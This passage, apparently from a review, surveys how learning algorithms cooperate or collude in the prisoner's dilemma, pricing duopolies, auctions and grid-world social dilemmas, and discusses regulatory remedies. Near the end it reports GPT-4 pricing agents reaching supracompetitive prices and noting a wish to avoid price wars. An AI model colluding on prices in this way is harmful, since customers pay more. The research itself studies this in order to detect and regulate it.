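The rewards in their prisoner's dilemma depend on a number g between 1 and 2. On a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0, defecting earns 2/g − 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. This gain is 0.43 when g = 1.4 and 0.07 when g = 1.87. As *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises their result, the cooperative phases vanish when the exploration rate ε exceeds a threshold that rises with g. When there is less to gain from defecting, the agents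 can therefore explore more without losing cooperation.

### The long-run outcome without memory

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024, revised 2026) studies ε-greedy agents that never stop exploring but explore very rarely. Its proof covers the prisoner's dilemma and a class of pricing games and auctions.

Two Q-learners that never explore eventually get stuck, possibly at mutual cooperation. With a discount factor of 0, for example, if both agents value cooperating at 3 and defecting at less, they cooperate forever. Rare exploration makes the pair move between the states where it would otherwise get stuck. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the agents spend in it doesn't shrink to zero as the exploration rate ε does.

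Xu and Zhao prove that only the Nash state is stochastically stable. In this state, both agents defect, and their Q-values are correct for an opponent that always defects. Leaving it requires both agents to explore in the same round, whereas a single exploration by one agent is enough to leave any other state where they can get stuck. At ε = 0.001, an agent takes its less-preferred action about once in 2,000 rounds, but both agents do so together only about once in four million rounds.

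Cooperation between two agents with a discount factor of 0 can break down. Each time the first agent tries defecting while the second cooperates, it gets 5 and raises its estimate for defecting. Eventually that estimate passes 3 and the agent defects regularly. The second agent now gets 0 for cooperating. If its estimate for defecting is 0.5, it keeps cooperating until its estimate for cooperating falls below 0.5, and then defects too.

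Defecting now earns the first agent only 1, and it still values cooperating at 3, so it tries cooperating again. But the second agent keeps defecting, so the first soon learns that cooperating earns nothing, and both end up defecting. At other starting values, the agents might happen to switch back to cooperation together, but Xu and Zhao prove that there is always a series of single explorations that leads to the Nash state.

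### Why the wait can be so long

Xu and Zhao estimated how long this takes by treating learning as a random walk of L steps towards the Nash state. Each exploration moves the pair one step closer with probability p, moves it one step back with probability q, or leaves it where it is. Starting from the far end, the expected number of explorations is

$$\frac{1}{p-q}\Big[L-\frac{q}{p-q}\Big(1-(q/p)^L\Big)\Big]$$

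With L = 20 steps, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the walk takes about 180 explorations, compared with about 99,500 if p and q are swapped. At ε = 0.00001, explorations are roughly 100,000 rounds apart, so swapping p and q lengthens the wait from about 18 million rounds to about 10 billion. Xu and Zhao estimated L, p and q from simulations of a pricing game, and the model's predictions closely matched the waiting times, including at settings they had not used for the estimates.

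Exploration can move the agents back towards cooperation because a Q-learner adds the discounted value of its best action to every reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent's highest Q-value is 30, for defecting. It tries cooperating against a defector and gets 0, the worst possible reward. The update moves its estimate for cooperating towards 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, so an estimate of 20 would rise.

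A higher discount factor strengthens this effect, making backward steps more likely. It also makes the agents learn more slowly from the rewards themselves, which lengthens the walk. Together, these changes make the waiting time grow faster than exponentially with the discount factor.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the time before agents reach mutual defection also rises steeply with g, because trying defection changes little when defecting is only slightly better than cooperating. Even so, simulated agents eventually reached mutual defection at g = 1.87, with a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.005 and ε = 0.00001.

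Raising the learning rate shortened the wait at g = 1.4, but at g = 1.6 it lengthened the wait over a range of rates, because larger updates also undo more progress.

### Disagreements about agents without memory

Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, which keeps ε fixed and lets the learning rate shrink to zero, predicts lasting cycles of cooperation. Xu and Zhao's theory predicts eventual defection, but it keeps the learning rate fixed and lets ε shrink to zero, so both can be correct. With infinitely small learning steps, two agents that start with the same Q-values stay identical. With larger steps, chance makes them differ, and one can begin to exploit the other.

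But the two papers do conflict over how real Q-learners behave at particular settings. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory fitted simulations well at their original settings. Xu and Zhao found large discrepancies when they changed those settings:

| Change | Theory for very small learning steps | Xu and Zhao's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| ε falls from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation | Less cooperation when g is 1.6 or below |
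| Discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.01 | No effect | Much less cooperation when g is 1.6 or below |
| Learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.005, with ε = 0.00001 | Simulations should match the theory better | They match it less well, with cooperation only when g is about 1.8 or above |

These simulations used the actual algorithm, so they are better evidence than the smooth equations about learners with ordinary step sizes.

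Xu and Zhao's theorem doesn't cover Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent is less likely to try an action the further its Q-value is below the best one. At a temperature of T = 0.1, an agent tries an action with a Q-value 1 below the best about once in 22,000 rounds, and an action 2 below about once in 485 million. Two agents are as unlikely to both try actions 1 below the best in the same round as one agent is to try an action 2 below. A state that takes two simultaneous explorations to leave is therefore not always more stable than a state that takes one.

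In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derived a formula that uses the learning rate and the rewards to determine whether memoryless learners end up cooperating or defecting as their exploration dies out. Xu and Zhao acknowledge that, in Dolgopolov's analysis, mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration. That result describes temperatures approaching zero, so it doesn't contradict the collapse of cooperation that Goll and colleagues observed at T = 1.

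### Policies that remember one round

An agent that remembers the last round can choose a different action after each of its four possible outcomes, which gives 16 policies. Three of them can be equilibria when both agents use the same one. The last column shows how often both agents would cooperate if they followed the policy but explored with ε = 0.1:

| Policy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After one cooperated and one defected | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
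|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | 0.25% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 2.5% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 82% |

Agents that play grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift punish a defection, but only win-stay-lose-shift quickly restores cooperation. If both agents play win-stay-lose-shift and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. If both play grim trigger, they keep defecting until they happen to explore in the same round.

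Whether win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium depends on the rewards. Suppose a lone defector gets 4, mutual cooperators get 3 each, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that defects gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when both defect. With little exploration, defecting therefore lowers the agent's total discounted reward if the discount factor is above 0.5. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the immediate gain is 2, and defecting raises that total at any discount factor below 1.

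### Learning to win-stay-lose-shift

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved that Q-learners that start out always defecting can learn win-stay-lose-shift. They studied self-play, in which both agents choose their actions from the same table of Q-values.

The proof requires some of the starting Q-values to be optimistic. With the rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, the table could start like this:

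| Previous round | Q-value of cooperating | Q-value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperated | 5 | 6 |

Without exploration, the agents defect every time at first. The Q-value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 4 towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Once it drops below 3, they cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

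While the agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only about 4.4, so its Q-value falls from 6. Once it drops below 5, the Q-value of cooperating, the agents cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and so have learned win-stay-lose-shift. The Q-value of continuing to cooperate then rises towards 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, so they don't switch back.

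This proof relies heavily on the shared table. Without exploration, the agents always take the same action, so neither can exploit the other. Bertrand and colleagues proved that with a small learning rate and little exploration, the agents still reach either win-stay-lose-shift or the alternating policy with high probability, but they did not prove that the agents stay there.

In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, cooperation was more likely when the learning rate and the exploration rate ε were small, and it never emerged at ε = 0.2. After training against a random opponent, learners that used a neural network instead of a table also reached win-stay-lose-shift in self-play. The researchers also cite earlier simulations in which agents with separate tables kept changing policies but used win-stay-lose-shift most of the time.

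### How much of the time the agents cooperate

Agents that never stop exploring may keep moving between cooperative and uncooperative policies. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measured how much time the agents spent using each kind. Each agent had its own Q-table, and the learning and exploration rates stayed constant.

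Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated Q-learners and fitted a boundary between the settings that favoured cooperation and those that favoured defection. The simulated agents' cooperation rates had a correlation of more than 0.8 with those of people in laboratory experiments.

Meylahn and Schäfer derived a boundary from the Q-values. An agent abandons a policy when chance reverses the order of its two Q-values after some outcome, which is more likely when the two values are close. They compared the smallest gap between the two values under win-stay-lose-shift with the smallest gap under always defect, and predicted that the policy with the larger smallest gap would dominate.

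For example, suppose agents get 8 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With very little exploration, an agent using win-stay-lose-shift gains 2 by defecting but loses 7 in the next round, so its smallest gap is 7γ − 2. Under always defect, cooperating lowers an agent's reward from 1 to 0, so the gap is 1. The two gaps are equal when γ = 3/7, or about 0.43.

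With more exploration, the critical discount factor is

$$\gamma_{\text{crit}}=\frac{2\,(r_{DC}+r_{DD}-r_{CC}-r_{CD})}{(1-\varepsilon)\big[2(r_{CC}-r_{DD})-\varepsilon\,(r_{DC}+r_{CC}-r_{DD}-r_{CD})\big]}$$

where r_DC is the reward of a lone defector, r_CD that of a lone cooperator, and r_CC and r_DD the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Applied to the two sets of rewards used above, it gives these minimum discount factors:

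| Rewards (lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, lone cooperator) | For an equilibrium, with almost no exploration | To dominate, with almost no exploration | To dominate at ε = 0.1 | To dominate at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 1, 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | None is high enough | None is high enough | None is high enough |

In the first game, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.6 would change the prediction from mostly cooperation to mostly defection. In the second game, the always-defect strategy is predicted to dominate even when win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium.

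Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of rewards and settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Its predictions of whether cooperative policies would dominate had macro F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where perfect predictions score 1 and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5.

It did less well at predicting the agents' behaviour. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both agents would defect in at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both would cooperate in at least half. Near the boundary, one agent cooperated while the other defected in many rounds, and the agents took each role equally often. The boundary therefore shows where mutual defection stops dominating, but mutual cooperation doesn't always start to dominate there.

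The theory behind the boundary is partly heuristic. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that the agents keep returning to every pair of policies in which each is the best response to some policy, but only for learning rates below a critical value. Their formula puts that value below 0.0004 for all the discount factors tested, while the simulated agents had learning rates of at least 0.1. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair of policies eventually stops depending on the starting point. At lower learning and exploration rates, the simulated shares often still depended on the starting point after 200 million rounds, and the boundary's predictions were less accurate in such cases.

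These results are consistent with Xu and Zhao's theorem, which applies only to agents without memory, and with the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. With rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, agents that share a Q-table can learn win-stay-lose-shift from the right starting values. If the agents have separate tables and keep exploring, defection should dominate in the same game, according to Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary.

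## Why learning algorithms set high prices

Two sellers can cooperate by keeping their prices high. Unlike the cooperation that two players learn in a prisoner's dilemma, this affects other people, because customers pay more.

Much of the research uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each customer buys one of them or nothing, and the share who buy from seller *i* at price *pᵢ* is

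$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 0.25, applied to customers. The one-shot Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92. If each seller could choose only between these two, the profits would be:

| | Charge 1.92 | Charge 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
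| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price. If both move from the low price to the high one, they gain a combined 0.23, while customers lose about 0.39 in consumer surplus, the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay. The move therefore raises social welfare if we count only the sellers, but lowers it if we also count the customers.

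### A simulated duopoly

Calvano and colleagues let each seller choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remember both prices from the previous round. That gives 225 possible states and 3,375 Q-values per seller. The sellers used a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. Their ε-greedy exploration rate fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. A run ended once neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

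Over 1,000 runs, the two sellers captured on average 85% of the extra profit available from charging the monopoly price instead of the Nash price. This share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, two sellers captured between 70% and 90% of this extra profit.

Sellers can learn to set supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the one-shot Nash price, without learning to collude. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To test for it, Calvano and colleagues took the policies the sellers had learned, forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, and observed how the sellers priced afterward.

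When both sellers had been charging 1.78 and one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut its price first lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. The sellers never learned grim trigger, a strategy that responds to any price cut with permanently low prices, probably because one exploratory cut would have trapped them at those prices.

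Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts and then forgive them. Two other results support this. At a discount factor of 0.35, where future punishment matters much less, the sellers captured only 16% of the extra profit. Sellers without memory, which can't punish at all, also gained little. If poor learning alone explained the high prices, the sellers should have set them in these cases too.

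### High prices without punishment

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulated sellers that set high prices with no memory and a discount factor of 0. Their products were identical and cost 2 to make, and customers bought from the cheaper seller as long as its price was no higher than 10. The Nash price was therefore just above 2. Each seller always charged the price with the highest Q-value, but the Q-values started between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so the sellers tried many prices before settling.

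Asker and colleagues compared two ways of updating the estimates. With asynchronous updating, as in ordinary Q-learning, a seller learns only about the price it has just charged. With synchronous updating, it also works out what every other price would have earned against its rival's actual price. The median price was 8.34 with asynchronous updating, and no run ended below 5.06. With synchronous updating, all 100 runs ended at 2.13, after only about 105 rounds.

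Suppose both sellers charge 8. They split the customers, and each earns (8 − 2)/2 = 3. Either could earn 5.9 by charging 7.9, but it may have tried 7.9 earlier, when its rival charged less, and sold nothing. If its estimate for 7.9 has fallen below 3, an asynchronous seller never tries that price again. A synchronous seller keeps raising the estimate towards 5.9 and soon undercuts its rival. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the asynchronous result to the same spontaneous coupling they found in the prisoner's dilemma.

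Synchronous updating requires knowledge that a seller may not have, such as its rival's price and how customers respond to prices. But when Asker and colleagues gave asynchronous sellers only the information that a higher price never increases sales, prices still fell, and by much more than when they added random exploration. Adding competitors also lowered prices, from a median of 2.84 with three asynchronous sellers to 2.03 with five.

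Synchronous updating doesn't always produce competitive prices. When the synchronous sellers remembered past prices and valued future profits, their prices ended above the Nash price, though well below those of the asynchronous sellers. Xu and Zhao prove that synchronous updating leads to the Nash price in a class of pricing games, but they cite a study in which it reduced competition in second-price auctions with three unequal bidders.

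Replying in *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguish genuine collusion, in which sellers avoid price cuts because rivals would retaliate, from spurious collusion, in which sellers overlook a chance to earn more. They accept that Asker's sellers colluded spuriously. They attribute this to the sellers exploring only because their initial estimates were high, so that exploration stopped once the estimates fell.

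To test this, Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers without memory in a similar market, with a cost of 1 and a maximum price of 2. Sellers with high starting values and no random exploration again settled on high prices. Sellers that started with neutral values and explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Random explorers that also had a memory and a high discount factor captured more than 80% of the monopoly profit and responded to price cuts with price wars.

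The reply shows that poor exploration can't explain every high price. Still, exploration may not reliably remove spurious collusion. Asker and colleagues found that adding a period of random exploration to high starting values had only a limited effect. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that sellers who experiment only for a limited time can settle on high prices that may or may not be an equilibrium.

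### Testing the punishment explanation

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) rebuilt Calvano's market and trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million rounds each. Its collusion index, which is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.77. Two sellers who both charge that price capture about 86% of the extra profit, so the results closely match Calvano's.

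Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and forced one seller to cut its price. This led to the familiar price war, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller again cut its price, on average to about 1.51, before prices recovered. This cut is hard to explain as punishment, because a seller gains customers when its rival raises its price.

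Epivent and Lambin had already reported such responses. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues pointed out that grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price, including a rise, so the collusion could still be genuine. But they found it puzzling that sellers would learn by trial and error to punish a price rise.

Each seller's next price depends only on the last two prices, so one can follow a trained pair from each of the 225 states to see where it ends up. In 89% of pairs, every state led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices. This explains the recovery, since such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance, whatever caused it.

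Returning to cooperation from every state doesn't rule out punishment, since two agents that play win-stay-lose-shift do this and also punish defections. Calvano and colleagues had found the same pattern in 92% of their runs and took it as a sign that the sellers could restart cooperation. Whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable matters more.

In 92% of pairs, a seller lost money if it cut its price for one round and then went back to its usual policy. But a seller can also keep adjusting its price after the first cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each partner's fixed policy and found that it would raise a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already following such a plan. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano's stopping rule, the average gain from switching to the best plan was 10.4%.

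The sellers also hadn't learned a strategy that worked with other partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different runs, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When sellers faced an opponent that began at a high price and played grim trigger, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds and never got the high price back.

On this evidence, prices stay high mainly because the sellers stop exploring before they discover how to undercut each other profitably. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent is right about what happens but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

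Calvano's 2020 paper argues against a purely mechanical explanation. After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before returning to the old level. This would be odd if prices were simply settling back, but it makes sense as punishment. The evidence is weak, because a policy with 225 separate entries could return to the old prices by an indirect route without any punishment being involved. The effect of the discount factor is harder to explain unless future losses play some role.

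The two sides agree that a brief price cut usually doesn't pay and that a cleverer plan often would. But the 17.5% gain assumes that the seller knows its partner's whole policy and that the partner never adapts. A real seller would have to find the plan by experimenting, and might lose money in the process.

### Sellers who ignore their rivals

Firms often use simpler software than Q-learning. A seller can use its own past prices and sales to estimate how demand depends on its price, charge the price that looks best, and update the estimate after each round. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when every seller does this and leaves its rivals' prices out of the estimate.

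Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and each one's sales are

$$20-3p+p_{\text{rival}}$$

The Nash price is 4 and the monopoly price is 5. Both sellers first try random prices that average 3. These prices are unrelated, so each seller correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 loses 3 sales. Because its rival charges 3 on average, each seller estimates its demand at price p as 23 − 3p, and its best price is 23/6, or about 3.83.

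Both sellers therefore raise their prices at about the same time. Each seller's data now include early rounds when both prices were low and later rounds when both were higher. In the later rounds, each seller lost fewer customers than it would have if only its own price had risen. It therefore underestimates how much customers respond to its price, and raises it again.

If the two prices always moved together, each seller would estimate its demand as 20 − 2p and charge 5, the monopoly price. Each could arrive at this price without punishing the other, communicating with it or even knowing that it exists.

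Baek and colleagues prove that this can happen in the limit where the initial prices vary very little and the sellers then keep setting prices for a very long time. If all sellers start from the same average price, they end at the monopoly price when that average is below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, and stay at the average when it is between the two. When two sellers start from different averages, prices end above the Nash level for at least a quarter of the possible combinations of averages. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston also quickly produced high prices.

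Baek's sellers experiment only at the start, but those in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) keep adding random amounts to their prices. If these experiments remain large enough, each seller learns how customers respond to its own price, and prices converge to the Nash level even though the sellers ignore their rivals. If the experiments shrink too fast, prices can settle at many different levels, some close to the monopoly price.

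Wu and Zeevi also let some sellers include rivals' prices in their estimates. These informed sellers earned more than the others, and the market converged to competitive prices. If sellers can choose their method, each does best by becoming informed. So high prices that depend on every seller ignoring rivals' prices may not last once one of them looks for a better method.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, reach a similar conclusion about Q-learning. They let two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from 1,000 combinations, and simulated all one million pairings. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Settings that led to very high prices were best for the two designers as a group, but, as in the congestion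 game, at least one designer would have wanted to change them.

### Market rules as reward design

A marketplace can't choose its sellers' learning rules, but its own rules affect what the sellers earn. In a first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder pays its own bid, while in a second-price auction it pays the second-highest bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that Q-learners bid well below the item's value to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

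Suppose two bidders each value an advertising slot at 1 and both bid 0.20. In a first-price auction, a bidder does best to raise its bid by the smallest possible step, say to 0.25. A bid of 0.80 would also win, but it would cost 0.80. The bids therefore stay close together, which makes it easier for the bidders to return to low bids after experimenting. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.80, so it has no reason to keep its bid close to its rival's.

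Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won. With that information, a bidder can calculate what its other bids would have earned, much as Asker's synchronous sellers did.

Online platforms can also reward low prices. In the market from the start of this section, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.89, about one step on the price grid, raises its profit by only about 5%. If the platform displayed only the cheaper product and chose at random when prices were equal, the same cut would double the seller's average profit, from 0.27 to 0.54. Sellers would then find it much harder to keep prices high, but customers would have less choice.

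Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied milder rules that give cheaper sellers more exposure. According to a summary by Asker and colleagues, such rules can limit collusion even among Q-learners and can benefit both customers and the platform. However, the strongest effects may require the platform to treat sellers differently based on their past prices.

Sellers on many platforms also bid for advertising, and cooperation on those bids can benefit customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated Q-learners that chose both a price and a bid for the top advertising slot. Sellers gain by coordinating on high prices, but they also gain by coordinating on low bids, which reduce their advertising costs.

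When customers find it hard to search beyond the first few products, the top slot is valuable, so competing sellers bid heavily for it and pass the cost on to customers. Learning algorithms kept their bids low instead, and saved so much that their prices ended below the competitive level. The platform lost advertising revenue but earned more commission from the extra sales. When it set a minimum bid to recover the lost revenue, the sellers coordinated on even lower bids, and raising the commission rate worked better.

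Zhao and Berman also examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon. Prices were lower where high search costs coincided with heavy use of pricing algorithms, as the simulations predicted. They had to infer both search costs and algorithm use from rankings, sales and price movements, so the results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

### Evidence from real markets and people

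The best-known field study is of German fuel stations. Stations don't announce when they adopt pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. According to Asker and colleagues, an early version of the study found that margins rose by up to 38%. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. This suggests that the increase came from weaker competition and not just from better demand forecasts, which should also have helped a station that adopted alone.

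Evidence from other markets is mixed. Zhao and Berman cite one study that links pricing algorithms to higher rents and lower occupancy in US apartment buildings. In another study they cite, algorithms on an online marketplace raised prices in repeating cycles to get competitors to raise theirs. But as Calvano and colleagues noted in their 2023 reply, field studies usually can't show why prices rose, because retaliation, incomplete learning and misjudged demand could all produce the same price data.

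People also decide whether to use an algorithm and whether to follow its advice. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants play a game in which two sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 4. One group could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole game, a second could follow or override its advice, and a third had no algorithm.

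The algorithm had learned win-stay-lose-shift through Q-learning. It charged 4 as long as its rival did, and responded to a price cut by charging 1 in the next round. When both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A seller that undercut the algorithm by charging 3 earned 180 in that round, but only 30 in the next if both then charged 1. Its total over the two rounds was 210, compared with 240 if it had kept charging 4.

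Participants adopted the algorithm between 45% and 86% of the time, and more often when they could override it. In the first of five games, prices were highest among participants who could hand it full control. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with an algorithm than in the group without one. Participants repeatedly overrode its advice or undercut rivals who used it, and they adopted it less often as they gained experience. An algorithm that colludes perfectly with a copy of itself can make a market more competitive when people are involved.

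Language models can reach high prices without the long training that makes Q-learning hard to use in a real market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Each seller's model received a written record of past prices and profits, along with its own notes from earlier rounds. The sellers reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, while Calvano's Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

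The instructions did not tell the models to collude, but small changes in their wording had a large effect on prices. The models also wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid price wars. These results show that the problem can arise, but GPT-4 is now an old model, so they are not a reliable guide to how much current models would charge.

### What regulators could target

In most countries, sellers break the law if they agree on prices, but not if each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. If algorithms have learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, regulators can demand a copy of the algorithm and test how it responds to a cut in a simulated market, as Calvano and colleagues point out. This gives regulators an advantage over those who investigate human managers.

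*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) goes further and proposes detecting and dismantling the punishments. This should work if sellers keep prices high for fear of retaliation. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that the sellers just haven't found a better plan, removing the punishments may change little. To distinguish these cases, a regulator would have to test how the algorithm responds to price rises as well as cuts, pair it with unfamiliar rivals, and calculate how much a seller could earn from the best deviation.

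The audit suggests disrupting the pairs, for example by encouraging new sellers to enter or requiring firms to retrain their algorithms, but the benefit may be temporary. When Calvano and colleagues paired Q-learners with new partners and let them continue learning, the sellers' share of the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss. The recovery took tens of thousands of rounds, less than a tenth of the original training time.

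Some legal scholars have proposed banning algorithms that base their prices on rivals' past prices. That would prevent retaliation, but it could make other problems worse. The sellers in Baek's model reach high prices because they ignore their rivals, and Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers bring prices down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which some Q-learners remembered only their own last price. These Q-learners' high prices survived when they met new rivals, but those of ordinary Q-learners did not. If incomplete learning causes the high prices, regulators should want sellers to know more about demand and each other's current prices.

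Under the legal rule Carissimo and colleagues propose, firms could use algorithm settings that are each firm's best response to the others', but could not jointly choose settings to raise prices. This would matter most when one company or platform supplies the algorithms for several competing sellers. The rule would be hard to apply, because the best settings depend on what the firm is trying to maximise. In their study, the designers who chose the settings counted all the profit earned over 40,000 rounds, including losses from exploration. A firm that trains its algorithm in a simulator doesn't lose money on that exploration, so it might choose quite different settings without any agreement with its rivals.

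## Changing the reward or the rule in complex social dilemmas

In prisoner's dilemmas and pricing games, an agent has only a few actions, and it is clear which ones count as cooperating. In larger simulated worlds, no single action counts as cooperating. An agent sees a small image of its surroundings, moves around a grid, and cooperates or defects through hundreds of small decisions, such as whether to eat one more apple. There are too many possible images to store a Q-value for each, so agents use neural networks to estimate values or choose actions.

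### Sequential social dilemmas

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test for whether such a world is a social dilemma. The researcher sorts learned policies into cooperating and defecting ones, for instance by how often an agent attacks the other. Pairing these policies and averaging their total rewards gives a two-by-two table like that of the prisoner's dilemma. For the world to be a sequential social dilemma, mutual cooperation must be better than both mutual defection and being exploited, and agents must have a reason to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator earns more reward than cooperating) or fear (mutual defection is better than being exploited).

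In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent for a while. The attacker gets no direct reward for this, but it can then collect apples without competition. Independent deep Q-learners fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn a reward if they are both nearby when one catches it. Both games reduce to a prisoner's dilemma in the two-by-two table, but according to DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, agents with a greater capacity for complex strategies cooperated less in Gathering and more in Wolfpack. The table shows what each policy earns but not how hard it is to learn, and hunting together takes close coordination.

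Most later work uses two games described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In Harvest, each apple is worth 1, and apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents collect every apple in an area, nothing grows there again until the game restarts. In Cleanup, the game from the LIO experiments, apples need a clean river to grow, but cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard. Agents in both games can also fine each other with a beam.

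Groups of five selfish actor–critic learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game. Such failures depend on the learning rule as well as the rewards. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained selfish agents in Harvest with two learning rules. Agents using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, stripped the orchard and never recovered, however long they trained. Deep Q-learners with the same rewards also overharvested at first. They gradually learned restraint but needed far more training.

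Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from recent experience. Once the agents are greedy, that experience contains little except depleted orchards. Deep Q-learners also learn from stored older experience, which may include times when apples were plentiful.

### Caring about others' rewards

The most direct change to the rewards is to give each agent some of what the others earn:

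$$u_i=(1-w)\,r_i+w\,r_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives weight w to the other agent's reward and 1 − w to its own. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − w), so the agent prefers to cooperate when w is above 0.4. If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1, so it prefers to cooperate when w is above 0.2.

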